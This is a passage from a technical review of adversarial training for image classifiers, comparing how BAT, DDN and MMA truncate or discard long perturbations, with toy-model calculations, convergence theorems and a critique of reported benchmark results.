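| Truncate at the median | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
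| Discard above the mean | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Truncate at a preset 1 (as in DDN training) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 |
| Discard from a preset 1 upwards (as in MMA) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 |

Xie and colleagues chose the mean as the cutoff by considering two points separated by a straight boundary, where the points' distances to the boundary average half the gap between them. They leave other adaptive cutoffs to future work.

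### DDN training and its preset maximum

Rony and colleagues use their DDN attack for training in a simpler way. For each image, they run 100 iterations of the attack, take the closest adversarial example it finds, and truncate its perturbation if it is longer than a preset maximum ε. The maximum is 2.4 for MNIST and 1 for CIFAR-10, both in ℓ2. The loss is

L(θ, x̃, y)

where x̃ is the resulting image. Unlike BAT's loss, it has no separate clean term.

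The preset maximum only caps the length of DDN's perturbations, which are otherwise just long enough to reach the model boundary, whereas PGD's perturbations usually have the full length ε. If an image lies 0.2 from the boundary, DDN training with a maximum of 1 uses a perturbation of about 0.2, while PGD training with ε = 1 would typically use one of length 1. Rony and colleagues say they aim to push the boundary away from each image a little at a time. They concede that their method lacks the theoretical guarantees of PGD training, but argue that the two should be compared empirically because PGD training only approximates its own inner problem in practice.

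How often the maximum applies depends on the stage of training. For CIFAR-10, Rony and colleagues saved time by training for 200 epochs on ordinary images and then for only 30 on DDN examples. An ordinarily trained network of that design has a mean model margin of about 0.13, so a maximum of 1 would rarely apply at first. The finished model, however, still classified 39.9% of test images correctly under attacks of length 1, so roughly that share of images would need perturbations longer than the maximum to fool it. On MNIST, the median length needed to fool the finished model was 2.55, which is above the maximum of 2.4. If training images behaved like test images, DDN training was by then truncating more than half of its perturbations. The maximum can therefore become close to a fixed budget for a large part of the data.

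Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *MMA Training* that when DDN finds no adversarial example, it returns the clean image, and the model trains on that. This replaces the example rather than truncating it, and the image contributes exactly what it would in ordinary training. Such failures should be rare, at least early in training, since DDN with 100 iterations succeeded on all the images that Rony and colleagues tested against ordinarily trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

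The model trains on the clean image only when DDN fails to find an adversarial example. If DDN finds one at a large distance, such as 5, the model trains on a truncated version of it.

### MMA training and the threshold d_max

MMA starts from a different idea of what a large perturbation means. Ding and colleagues want to enlarge the model margin of every example up to a threshold, d_max, beyond which they consider it large enough. Their objective is

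min over θ of { Σ over correct i of max(0, d_max − d(xᵢ, yᵢ)) + β Σ over misclassified j of J(xⱼ, yⱼ) }

Here d is the model margin, J is an ordinary classification loss such as cross-entropy, and β sets the balance between the two sums. Images the model misclassifies have no margin to enlarge, so the model must first learn to classify them correctly.

The first sum is a hinge loss, which falls linearly as the margin grows and stays at zero once the margin reaches d_max. With d_max = 1, margins of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 3.0 contribute 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Enlarging any of the first four margins by 0.01 lowers the sum by 0.01, but enlarging the fifth doesn't change it, so the fifth image has no influence on this part of the objective.

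*Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu, 2023) also describes d_max as the setting that determines which points the learning concentrates on. The paper studies whether robust training makes it harder for people to get an automated decision reversed.

### From margins back to adversarial examples

Lowering the hinge loss requires knowing how the margin changes with θ, which is hard to work out directly because the margin is itself the answer to a minimisation problem. Ding and colleagues prove that training can reduce the hinge loss by lowering the loss at the nearest point on the model boundary, assuming that this point is unique and that the functions involved are smooth enough.

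The linear classifier from before, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, illustrates the idea. The point (3, 4) has a margin of 4, and its nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). Changing b from −5 to −4.9 raises f by 0.1 everywhere, including at (0.6, 0.8), which is now on the correct side. The boundary has therefore moved away from (3, 4), and the new margin is 20.1/5 = 4.02.

Deep networks often have kinks where the smooth version of the theorem does not apply. For these cases, Ding and colleagues prove a weaker result: some change in θ lowers the loss at the nearest boundary point, and lowering that loss enlarges the margin. These results assume that the attack has found the nearest boundary point, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

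MMA thus becomes a form of adversarial training. For each batch, the algorithm sets aside the images that the model misclassifies and runs an attack on the rest to find the shortest successful perturbation, δ*. If the norm of δ* is below d_max, the algorithm adds x + δ* to a batch of adversarial examples. Otherwise, it adds nothing for that image.

MMA actually discards perturbations based on their norm, which neither BAT nor DDN training does. It drops a long perturbation because the image already seems robust enough, whereas BAT shortens one because something may have gone wrong.

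Some methods discard examples on grounds other than perturbation norm. *Less is More* (2018) improves robustness by removing original training images for which a model's confidence falls below a threshold such as 0.9999, without measuring any perturbation. The removed images probably have small margins, since low confidence tends to go with a small margin, whereas MMA drops the adversarial examples of images with large margins.

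### How MMA measures the margin

Ding and colleagues use Adaptive Norm PGD instead of DeepFool. It first runs PGD with the norm found for the same image in the previous epoch, then keeps the perturbation's direction and adjusts only its length. If the PGD point fools the model, the attack searches between zero and the current length; otherwise, it searches between the current length and an upper limit. Ten rounds of bisection narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original width.

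The method searches along the chosen direction for a point slightly nearer than the model's decision boundary, so it underestimates the distance to that boundary. Ding and colleagues replace the gap between the two highest class scores with a smoother function, because the gap gave unstable gradients. The smoother function reaches zero where the probability of the correct class falls to one half. With ten classes, the model may still be right at that point, since the other half of the probability can be spread over nine other classes.

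The upper limit of MMA's search is 1.05 times d_max, which only saves the attack from looking further than it needs to. A search that reaches the limit without fooling the model presumably ends above d_max, and the algorithm drops the example. No adversarial example of length d_max or more enters the loss, so d_max bounds the perturbations used for training. Ding and colleagues nevertheless say that MMA, unlike DDN training, has no maximum-norm constraint. They mean that MMA never shortens a perturbation to a maximum length and trains on the result.

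A failed attack and a very robust image thus lead to the same outcome. Ding and colleagues state that if the attack finds no adversarial example, MMA treats the perturbation as very large and ignores it. An image with a small model margin may therefore drop out of the adversarial loss because the attack chose a poor direction. DDN training would then use the clean image, and the final version of MMA does the same in a weaker form.

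That version exists because training on the margin objective alone made the loss around each image very flat, and PGD then had trouble finding good perturbations. Ding and colleagues added the clean loss to make the surface steeper, with a weight of one third against two thirds for the MMA loss. They had tried three pairs of weights on CIFAR-10 and kept the best. The resulting weights depend on the image:

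| Image | Weight on clean loss | Weight on adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, margin below d_max | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Correct, margin at or above d_max, or attack failed | 1/3 | 0 |

Ding and colleagues usually set d_max above the ε of comparable PGD training, because MMA enlarges a margin only until it reaches d_max, whereas PGD training targets robustness at ε itself. For CIFAR-10, they tried d_max values of 12/255, 20/255 and 32/255 under ℓ∞, and 1, 2 and 3 under ℓ2. They describe robustness at 32/255 as impossible. For MNIST, they used 0.45 under ℓ∞, and 2, 4 and 6 under ℓ2.

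A d_max of 32/255 offers little protection against wrong labels, since perturbations of about that size can change the class of a CIFAR-10 image, according to work cited by Tramèr and colleagues. MMA keeps perturbations short mainly by using the shortest ones it can find. For d_max to keep copied labels correct, it would have to be much lower, and training would then stop enlarging margins much sooner.

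### What an oversized example still contributes

Truncation, replacement and discarding differ in how much the affected image can still change the model. A small calculation shows by how much. Dividing the w and b of the earlier classifier by 5 gives f(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1. The boundary stays where it was, but f now equals the distance to it, so f(3, 4) = 4. If f is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−f)). Its slope with respect to f has size

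1 / (1 + e^f)

The gradient with respect to θ is this number times the gradient of f, so the number scales each point's influence on the model. It is close to 1 for a badly misclassified point, one half for a point on the decision boundary, and close to 0 for a point that is confidently classified correctly.

The table gives the push from the image at (3, 4), whose DeepFool perturbation has length 4.08. The totals include each method's weights on its clean and adversarial losses.

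| Treatment | f at the altered point | Push from altered point | Push from clean image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DeepFool training with clean images | −0.08 | 0.52 | 0.018 | 0.54 |
| BAT, perturbation below the cutoff | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.018 | 0.44 |
| BAT, cutoff of 1 | 3.1 | 0.043 | 0.018 | 0.061 |
| DDN training, maximum of 1 | 3.0 | 0.047 | none | 0.047 |
| DDN training, attack failed | none | none | 0.018 | 0.018 |
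| MMA, d_max of 5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.006 | 0.34 |
| MMA, d_max of 1 | none | none | 0.006 | 0.006 |

When the long perturbation is accurate, truncating it removes most of its effect. With a cutoff of 1, BAT moves the image only 0.9 of the 4 units to the boundary. The model is still confident there, and the total push drops from 0.44 to 0.061, so truncation is much closer to discarding than it sounds. Real networks are more complicated than this one. Xie and colleagues also use label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability somewhat below 1 and changes the push from confident points. But the pattern should hold wherever the loss is low well inside a class.

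Truncation helps much more when the attack has overshot. Suppose the boundary is only 0.5 away in the direction DeepFool took, and DeepFool went past it to 4.08. BAT shortens the perturbation to 0.9, which is still across the boundary. If f falls by 1 per unit of distance, it is −0.4 there and the push is 0.60, so the model gets a useful correction from an attack that partly failed. A rule that discarded DeepFool perturbations longer than 1 would lose this example, although its margin is small and the model needs to train on it. MMA would probably keep it, since its attack searches along the chosen direction for the nearest crossing.

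Discarding works better than truncation when the cutoff is too loose. In the batch where one norm was 13.0, BAT trained on that image with the perturbation shortened to 2.70. If the image's true margin in that direction is 2, the shortened perturbation still moves it into another class, so the original label is still wrong. Discarding at the same cutoff of 3.0 would have removed the image. Truncation gives a correct label only if the cutoff is short enough to keep the image in its original class, while discarding needs only a cutoff that separates the bad perturbations from the good ones.

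MMA leaves an image out of the adversarial loss only while its margin exceeds d_max. It measures the margin again each time the image comes up, so the image returns to the adversarial loss if its margin shrinks below d_max. Until then, the image contributes only to the clean term, which makes up a third of the loss. As the model becomes more robust, more images exceed the threshold. With a low d_max, MMA would therefore gradually turn into ordinary training on clean images, except when an image's margin falls back below d_max.

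## Does a cutoff move the boundary to a better place, and faster?

In a model with two training points, truncating the longer perturbation makes the gradient that moves the boundary towards its best position more than twenty times larger. Xie and colleagues also claim that training without a cutoff cannot reach that position, but their proof doesn't show this. The model is also an unusually favorable case for BAT, because both points are equally far from the true boundary. When those distances differ, BAT can greatly shorten a harmless perturbation and still leave a harmful one long enough to cross the true boundary.

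### Two points and a movable boundary

Xie and colleagues put one training point at −1 with label 0 and another at +1 with label 1. The classifier gives label 1 the probability

p = σ(Wx + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The boundary is where p = 1/2, at x = −b/W. Its best position is 0, halfway between the points, because any other position is closer to one of them. Xie and colleagues also treat 0 as the true boundary.

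The loss for each example is half the squared difference between p and the label y, and training uses both the clean and the altered points. Xie and colleagues add a small penalty on W and b, which the calculations here ignore. Each example contributes

(p − y) · p(1 − p)

to the gradient in b. Examples with label 0 contribute positive amounts, which lower b and push the boundary to the right. Examples with label 1 push it to the left.

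Suppose W is 5 and b is 2.5, so the boundary is at −0.5, too close to the left point. Xie and colleagues plot the gradient for this case but don't give its values. The numbers below come from putting W and b into their equations.

The clean left point has p = 0.076 and contributes about 0.005. The clean right point is classified correctly with such high confidence that it contributes almost nothing. A perfect minimum-norm attack moves the left point by 0.5 and the right point by 1.5, which puts both on the boundary, where p = 0.5. Their contributions are then 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125, which cancel. The total is 0.005, all from the clean left point.

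The mean perturbation norm is 1.0, so BAT truncates the right point's perturbation from 1.5 to 1.0. The altered point is at 0, where p is 0.924, and its contribution shrinks from −0.125 to −0.005. The left point still contributes 0.125, and the total rises to 0.125.

The table repeats the calculation for other treatments and for a boundary that has almost reached the middle (W = 5, b = 0.1). Every row includes the clean points.

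| Treatment of the perturbations | Gradient in b, boundary at −0.5 | Gradient in b, boundary at −0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncut | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
| Scaled by 0.9, no cutoff | 0.043 | 0.0016 |
| Truncated at the mean | 0.125 | 0.0066 |
| Truncated at the mean, then scaled by 0.9 (BAT) | 0.111 | 0.0084 |
| Longer one discarded | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Fixed budget of 0.9 | 0.096 | 0.0154 |

With the boundary at −0.5, truncation accounts for most of BAT's gain. Scaling alone helps less, and scaling after truncation slightly weakens the gradient. Discarding the longer perturbation works best, by a small margin. Xie and colleagues' plot shows the same pattern, with the largest gradient when the right point isn't perturbed.

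Discarding looks much worse near the middle. With the boundary at −0.02, the norms are 0.98 and 1.02, and the rule drops the 1.02 perturbation because it is slightly above the mean. The left point then pushes the boundary to the right as hard as it did when the boundary was at −0.5. Once the boundary passes 0, the rule drops the other perturbation and the push reverses at full strength. With a constant learning rate, the boundary would jitter around the middle instead of settling there. Truncation avoids this because its push weakens as the two norms become equal.

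### How much of the speed-up is peculiar to this example?

The gain looks larger under squared loss than under cross-entropy, which most classifiers use. Under cross-entropy, each example contributes p − y to the gradient in b. With the boundary at −0.5, these contributions total 0.075 for untruncated perturbations and 0.50 for truncated ones. Truncation still speeds up the move by a factor of about 7, compared with 23 under squared loss. The factor is smaller because the clean left point pushes the boundary harder under cross-entropy.

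Real DeepFool perturbations also go slightly past the boundary, which makes training without a cutoff look worse. With the usual 2% overshoot, the altered points land at −0.49 and −0.53 instead of meeting at −0.5. The right point has gone further past the boundary and pushes harder, enough to outweigh the clean left point. The total gradient is about −0.0002, so the boundary would move very slightly away from the middle. However, this is only the first step from one starting position.

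W also changes during training and affects where the boundary lies. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for the boundary's speed that accounts for all the parameters. The speed is the rate at which training changes the classifier's score at the nearest boundary point, divided by the steepness of the score there. In the two-point model with squared loss, the boundary moves to the right at a speed of 0.0016 with untruncated perturbations and 0.032 with truncated ones, which is about 20 times as fast. Including W therefore hardly changes the comparison.

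### The three propositions

Xie and colleagues state three propositions about this model. According to Proposition 1, ordinary training and fixed-budget training can both reach the best boundary, but fixed-budget training gets there faster.

The proof supports this for budgets a little below 1. It shows that b = 0 solves the equations for a minimum, and that adding adversarial examples increases the curvature of the loss there, which determines how strongly training pulls a slightly displaced boundary back. When W = 5, the curvature in b is about 0.0002 with clean points alone and 0.154 when training also includes points altered by 0.9.

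A solution to the equations can still be a poor classifier. With a budget of 1.5, each altered point lands well onto the other point's side. By symmetry, b = 0 is still a solution, but W settles at about 0.73, and the model gives each clean point's correct label a probability of only 67%. In this model, an excessive fixed budget reduces confidence without moving the boundary.

The proof of proposition 2 does not support its claim that training on uncut minimum-norm perturbations cannot reach the best boundary. It shows only that when both altered points lie exactly on the current boundary, their contributions cancel, and the remaining equations have the same minimum as ordinary training. Xie and colleagues have already shown that ordinary training can reach the best boundary.

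The proof does show that the gradients are weak. Xie and colleagues say that they are almost half as large as in ordinary training, but this is because their equations give the clean loss half as much weight in adversarial training as in ordinary training. BAT's algorithm gives it full weight, and with that weighting the uncut perturbations would leave the gradient the same as in ordinary training.

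Minimum-norm examples cannot correct the boundary here because they move with it. Wherever the boundary goes, the attack puts both altered points on it again, and their effects on it cancel. A fixed-budget example stays in the same place, so it pushes the boundary back harder as the boundary drifts towards it.

This also explains a weakness in proposition 3, which says that BAT reaches the best boundary and has the same convergence property as training with the best fixed budget. Near the middle, BAT truncates only one of the two perturbations, so only that example stays in place when the boundary moves, while the other still follows the boundary almost completely. At W = 5, the strongest correction near the middle comes from a fixed budget of about 0.9, and BAT's correction in the table is a little over half as strong (0.0084 against 0.0154). BAT does better when the boundary is further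 away, at −0.5.

Xie and colleagues don't derive a rate of convergence for BAT. They argue that the cutoff keeps perturbations from crossing the best boundary, that scaling brings them close to where the curvature is greatest, and that neither step has much influence once the model is ideal. This argument is informal but makes proposition 3 plausible for two points, and they conjecture that the result extends to general neural networks. In the 2023 conference version, they still base the guarantee on a toy classification problem.

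### Other ways to find the middle

The same two points show what the threshold d_max does in MMA training, Ding and colleagues' method for enlarging margins. The points' margins always add up to 2, so enlarging one shrinks the other.

With a d_max of 3, MMA's hinge loss is 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 when the boundary is at −0.5 and 2 + 2 = 4 when it is at 0, so the loss doesn't favor moving the boundary to the middle. With a d_max of 1, the loss is 0.5 at −0.5 and 0 at the middle. This threshold makes the middle the best position because the right point, which is 1.5 from a boundary at −0.5, no longer adds to the loss there and so doesn't offset the benefit of moving the boundary away from the left point. The threshold has to be chosen well, since a d_max of 1.2 would make every position between −0.2 and 0.2 equally good.

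A cutoff isn't the only way to favour the vulnerable point. The method that Xu and colleagues propose, DyART, gives an example with margin R the cost

e^(−αR) / α

The slope of this cost has size e^(−αR), so enlarging a small margin lowers the cost more than enlarging a large one, and a larger α increases this difference. With α = 3, enlarging a margin of 0.5 lowers the cost about 20 times as much as enlarging a margin of 1.5 by the same small amount. The balance point is again the middle, but now both examples can stay in the loss. DyART also has a cutoff, since the cost is zero for margins above a threshold r₀. Xu and colleagues say this keeps the method from training on points too far from the clean data.

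### Stronger theorems for a fixed budget

The best-supported claims about speed concern fixed budgets and linear classifiers, on data that a straight boundary can separate. They involve the maximum margin, γ, which is the largest distance a straight boundary can keep from every training point. In the two-point model, γ is 1.

Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, study how long training takes to reach a margin of α when it uses perturbations of that length. For a simple learning rule called the perceptron, they prove that training makes at most

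((1 + α) / (γ − α))²

updates before every training point has a margin of at least α. This assumes that no training point is longer than 1. If γ = 1, the limit is 9 updates for α = 0.5 and 361 for α = 0.9. A longer perturbation secures a larger margin, but the guarantee weakens as α approaches γ and disappears when they are equal.

They prove a similar result for logistic regression, where the number of steps needed is at most polynomial in 1/(γ − α), whereas ordinary gradient descent can take exponentially long. Their example has one training point at (1, 0) and weights that start at (0, c). With a learning rate of 1, the margin stays below α for at least e^(c/(1−α)) steps, which is about 22,000 if c is 5 and α is 0.5.

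This speed guarantee depends on gradient updates as well as adversarial examples. Charles and colleagues also consider a learner that may choose any boundary that separates all the clean and adversarial examples seen so far. In the worst case, it can keep choosing boundaries with small margins for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the dimension.

In experiments on artificial data and on measurements of iris flowers, adversarial training quickly reached a margin of α, and the margin then grew more slowly. One would expect this if a perturbation loses most of its influence once the boundary has moved beyond it.

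*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) compares how quickly ordinary and adversarial training bring the boundary close to the one with the largest margin. Ordinary training gets there eventually, but in the paper's comparison, the number of steps it takes to reach an error of e in the boundary's direction grows like exp(1/e). For adversarial training with a well-chosen ℓ2 budget just below γ, the number grows like 1/e², apart from logarithmic factors. At an error of 0.05, these expressions are about 485 million and 400, but they leave out constants and the effect of the number of training examples, so they show only how differently the two methods scale.

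The faster rate requires setting the budget closer to γ as the planned number of steps increases. Li and colleagues prove that if the budget exceeds γ, adversarial training has the same solution as clean training with a penalty on the size of the weights. The two-point model with a budget of 1.5, where W settled at a small value, is a special case of this result.

Li and colleagues also trained small neural networks to distinguish the MNIST digits 2 and 9. Fixed-budget adversarial training lowered the loss on clean training images faster than ordinary training did, though the advantage was smaller for wider networks. They suggest that wider networks have larger margins and so need a larger budget.

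The theory for ℓ∞ perturbations is still developing. The earlier guarantee required a step size that shrinks exponentially with the square root of the input dimension. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) improves on the rate Li and colleagues proved, using an inequality that holds for any step size.

None of these theorems covers BAT, because its perturbations differ between examples and change as the model learns. But they show that an example can speed up training without reaching the boundary, and that a single budget can do this for every example if someone knows roughly how large γ is. An adaptive cutoff is appealing because it might find a suitable length without that knowledge. The mean norm gives exactly the right length for the two points, but only because of how they are arranged.

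### When the true margins are unequal

As long as the model boundary lies between −1 and +1, the two minimum-norm perturbations add up to 2. Their mean is therefore always 1, the true margin of both points, so BAT's cutoff is correct wherever in that range the model places its boundary.

Suppose examples A and B come from different parts of a dataset. A has a true margin of 0.2 and a perturbation of size 0.5, while B has a true margin of 2.0 and a perturbation of size 1.5. Both perturbations point straight at the true boundary.

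| Example | True margin | Perturbation | After truncation at 1.0 | After scaling by 0.9 | Across the true boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Yes |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.90 | No |

BAT shortens B's perturbation even though it was harmless at full length. A's perturbation crosses the true boundary but is shorter than the mean, so BAT doesn't truncate it. Scaling isn't enough to bring it back across the boundary, so the model trains on A with the wrong label. Discarding at the same cutoff would be no better, since it would remove B and keep A.

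No single cutoff suits both examples. A lower cutoff could protect A, but it would have to be 0.2 or less, or slightly higher if scaling then removed the last few hundredths of the perturbation. BAT would then cut B's perturbation to about a tenth of B's true margin.

The "best" boundary in the propositions is the one with the largest margin, which need not be the true boundary. If A and B lay on one line with the true boundary 0.2 from A and 2.0 from B, the largest-margin boundary would be halfway between them, 1.1 from each. BAT would then push the model boundary towards that halfway point and away from the true boundary. This problem does not arise in the two-point model because its true boundary is already in the middle.

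The mean can also be a poor guide to the model's own smallest margins. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) examines a simple example in which ordinary training increases the minimum margin while the average margin shrinks, and this continues after the training error reaches zero. A cutoff based on the average would then become stricter even though the most vulnerable example had become safer.

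In a deep network, moving the decision boundary away from some examples can move it closer to others. Xu and colleagues measured this for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, using fixed-budget PGD training with ε = 8/255. They took two partly trained networks, one with no robustness and the other with 42% robust accuracy, and calculated how a training step on a batch would move the boundary relative to each correctly classified image in it. Among the images with margins below 8/255, the boundary would move closer to 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other.

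Some movement of the boundary towards the data is unavoidable. In the two-point model, the boundary can only move away from the left point by approaching the right one. But the right point had more margin than it needed, whereas Xu and colleagues counted only images that were already vulnerable. They conclude that training should prioritize the smallest margins. BAT's cutoff does this when a long perturbation belongs to a safe example that is competing with a vulnerable one, as in the two-point model. It doesn't help when two vulnerable examples compete and both perturbations are below the mean.

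### The two-circles experiment

Xie and colleagues also tested BAT on two concentric circles, one for each class, with radii of 0.3 and 0.7. They sampled 5,000 training points and used a network with one hidden layer of six units. Because the data are two-dimensional, they could calculate the exact distance from each point to the model boundary instead of estimating it with an attack.

The ideal boundary is a circle of radius 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.2 to both the inner and outer circles. The network's boundary is a polygon, so its sides come closer to the inner circle and its corners closer to the outer one. The minimum margin is therefore at most 0.164 for a regular hexagon and 0.180 for a regular octagon.

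The experiment compared training methods and two stopping rules. Training stopped either at 100% accuracy or once the smallest margin, the measure of robustness, had converged.

| Training | Stopping rule | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% accuracy | 0 |
| Fixed budget of 0.1 | 100% accuracy | 0.13 |
| Ordinary | Smallest margin converges | 0.162 |
| Fixed budget of 0.1 | Smallest margin converges | 0.162 |
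| BAT | Smallest margin converges | 0.175 |

BAT came closest to the octagon's limit, with a margin of 0.175. Xie and colleagues describe its boundary as an exactly regular octagon, but such an octagon would have a slightly larger margin of 0.180.

The stopping rule affected the smallest margin more than BAT did. The margin was 0.045 larger with BAT than with the fixed budget and early stop, but 0.032 of that gain came from training the fixed-budget model for longer. When all the methods used the longer rule, BAT's smallest margin was only 0.013 larger than the others', and the fixed budget was no better than ordinary training.

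Even that 0.013 may reflect a difference in speed more than in where the boundary ends up. Xie and colleagues report that the smallest margin in ordinary training had not reached its maximum when the longer stopping rule ended training, and that reaching it would take about a million epochs. They suggest that after about 6,000 epochs the data are too far from the boundary to move it much, while BAT was still improving noticeably. This agrees with the two-point model, where ordinary training has the right minimum but approaches it very slowly.

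The fixed-budget comparison is also weak because Xie and colleagues show results for only one budget, 0.1, which is half the ideal margin. The linear theorems suggest that a budget closer to the maximum margin would work better, so a fair test would have included values such as 0.15 and 0.18.

There is no run with uncut DeepFool perturbations either, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the cutoff contributed. It probably had little effect late in training. If the boundary is a regular octagon in the best position, every point on the two circles has a margin between 0.18 and 0.22, so a cutoff at the mean could shorten an accurate perturbation by only about a tenth. BAT's scaling shortens every perturbation by at least that much. Any large effect of the cutoff would have to come earlier, while the boundary is still lopsided and the norms vary more.

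## Are models trained with a cutoff more robust than models trained with a fixed budget?

The results for BAT, DDN training and MMA do not show a reliable advantage over a fixed budget. In BAT's tests, shortening the perturbations raised clean accuracy and helped against small attacks, but weakened models against larger ones. DDN and MMA training both beat fixed-budget PGD training in their original papers. However, the model compared with DDN's was almost certainly trained under a different norm, and MMA fell behind when other researchers tested it with AutoAttack.

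### BAT on five image datasets

Xie and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, and FitNet-4, a deeper network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared BAT with ordinary training, training on uncut DeepFool perturbations, and fixed-budget training using FGSM or PGD. The fixed budgets were ℓ∞ values common in the literature: 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.024 (about 6/255) for the other datasets.

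They tested every model with five attacks. FGSM, random noise and PGD used fixed ℓ∞ budgets, and PGD took 20 steps, each a tenth of the budget. DeepFool (up to 10 steps) and Carlini–Wagner (up to 100) searched for small ℓ2 perturbations. The table shows the PGD results. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at the smallest and largest budgets tested.

| Dataset (PGD budgets) | Ordinary training | Fixed-budget PGD training | Uncut DeepFool training | BAT |
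|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.1, 0.3) | 99.3 / 23.8 / 0.5 | 98.7 / 98.0 / 93.8 | 97.9 / 95.1 / 22.7 | 98.5 / 95.6 / 5.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST (0.05, 0.2) | 92.3 / 5.1 / 3.3 | 85.7 / 81.7 / 7.5 | 87.5 / 72.9 / 11.3 | 88.8 / 79.4 / 5.8 |
| SVHN (0.001, 0.01) | 88.9 / 78.9 / 5.6 | 82.0 / 81.8 / 69.5 | 85.5 / 84.7 / 54.9 | 88.3 / 86.9 / 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (0.003, 0.03) | 92.0 / 76.4 / 39.5 | 84.0 / 83.7 / 46.6 | 81.3 / 80.8 / 50.1 | 85.8 / 83.4 / 46.8 |
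| CIFAR-100 (0.003, 0.03) | 66.9 / 39.3 / 13.1 | 57.5 / 56.0 / 24.4 | 59.4 / 56.1 / 23.4 | 63.7 / 58.7 / 17.1 |

On all five datasets, BAT did better than uncut DeepFool training on clean images and at the smallest budget, but worse at the largest budget. The gain in clean accuracy ranged from 0.6 points on MNIST to 4.5 on CIFAR-10. At the largest budget, accuracy was lower by between 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 19.4 on SVHN.

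BAT's lead at the smallest budget comes mostly from its higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, BAT lost 2.4 points of accuracy to the attack and DeepFool training without a cutoff lost only 0.5, but BAT started 4.5 points higher. Fashion-MNIST is the only dataset where BAT also lost fewer points (9.4 against 14.6).

The loss of robustness is clearest on SVHN. BAT kept nearly all the clean accuracy of ordinary training, but its robust accuracy fell to 35.5% at a budget of 0.01, which is less than 3/255. Under FGSM at 0.05, its accuracy was 7.2%, close to the undefended network's 5.4%, while DeepFool training without a cutoff reached 27.3%.

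On MNIST, with perturbations of size 0.3, BAT's accuracy was 88 points below the 93.8% of fixed-budget PGD training. Wrong test labels can explain at most a little of this gap. A perturbation of that size can turn one digit into another, but even perturbations that Tramèr and colleagues designed to do this succeeded on only about a fifth to a quarter of digits.

On CIFAR-10, BAT seems to have no such drawback. It was 1.8 points more accurate than fixed-budget PGD training on clean images and slightly more accurate against attacks with a budget of 0.03, although the fixed-budget model was trained with a smaller budget of 0.024. This would be the best evidence for BAT if the attacks were reliable.

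### What the cutoff itself changed

BAT differs from uncut DeepFool training in its scaling as well as its cutoff, so the table can't show how much each contributes. To separate the two effects, Xie and colleagues ran a further experiment on MNIST without the scaling. They trained a series of networks with preset cutoffs, from a value too high to affect any perturbation down to zero.

As the cutoff got tighter, clean accuracy rose and robustness to perturbations above the cutoff fell. Robustness to smaller perturbations hardly changed. One would expect this if a network mostly learns to resist perturbations of the lengths it trains on.

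Xie and colleagues then plotted BAT on the same graph. It landed near a bend in the curve: a slightly higher cutoff would have lowered clean accuracy sharply for little extra robustness, and a slightly lower one would have reduced robustness much more. So on MNIST, the mean norm seems to be a sensible automatic choice of cutoff. Clean accuracy varied by only about 1.4 points, though, from 97.9% with no cutoff (uncut DeepFool training) to 99.3% with a cutoff of zero (ordinary training).

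Lowering the scale factor ρ without any cutoff reduced robustness at every perturbation size, instead of mainly above a threshold. Clean accuracy changed most when ρ was close to 1, which is one reason for choosing 0.9.

The experiment supports the claim that a cutoff raises clean accuracy but reduces robustness to large perturbations, though it doesn't show why. Removing wrongly labelled examples could raise clean accuracy, but so could making the training examples easier. Xie and colleagues didn't check how many of the large perturbations had changed the digit. They also didn't compare truncation with discarding.

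### Signs that the attacks failed

The undefended CIFAR-10 network classified 39.5% of images correctly under PGD at 0.03, although it should have been the easiest to fool. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports 0% accuracy for ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and MobileNet networks under PGD at 8/255, or about 0.031. Under FGSM at 0.05, Xie and colleagues' undefended network reached 56.0% accuracy, higher than every network trained on adversarial examples.

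The ℓ2 attacks have similar problems. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations had a mean norm of 0.029, about five times the 0.0055 that Carlini–Wagner needed. DeepFool's mean for the PGD-trained network was 0.022, which would make the undefended network harder to fool. Carlini–Wagner's mean for the PGD-trained network was 0.013, larger than for the undefended one, as expected.

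The Carlini–Wagner results are not quite consistent with each other either. Under this attack, the undefended network kept 20.7% accuracy at a norm of 0.03. If those images really needed larger perturbations, they alone would bring the mean perturbation norm to at least 0.207 × 0.03 = 0.0062, more than the reported 0.0055. The attack probably found no adversarial example for many of them, and these failures were probably included in the mean as very small perturbations.

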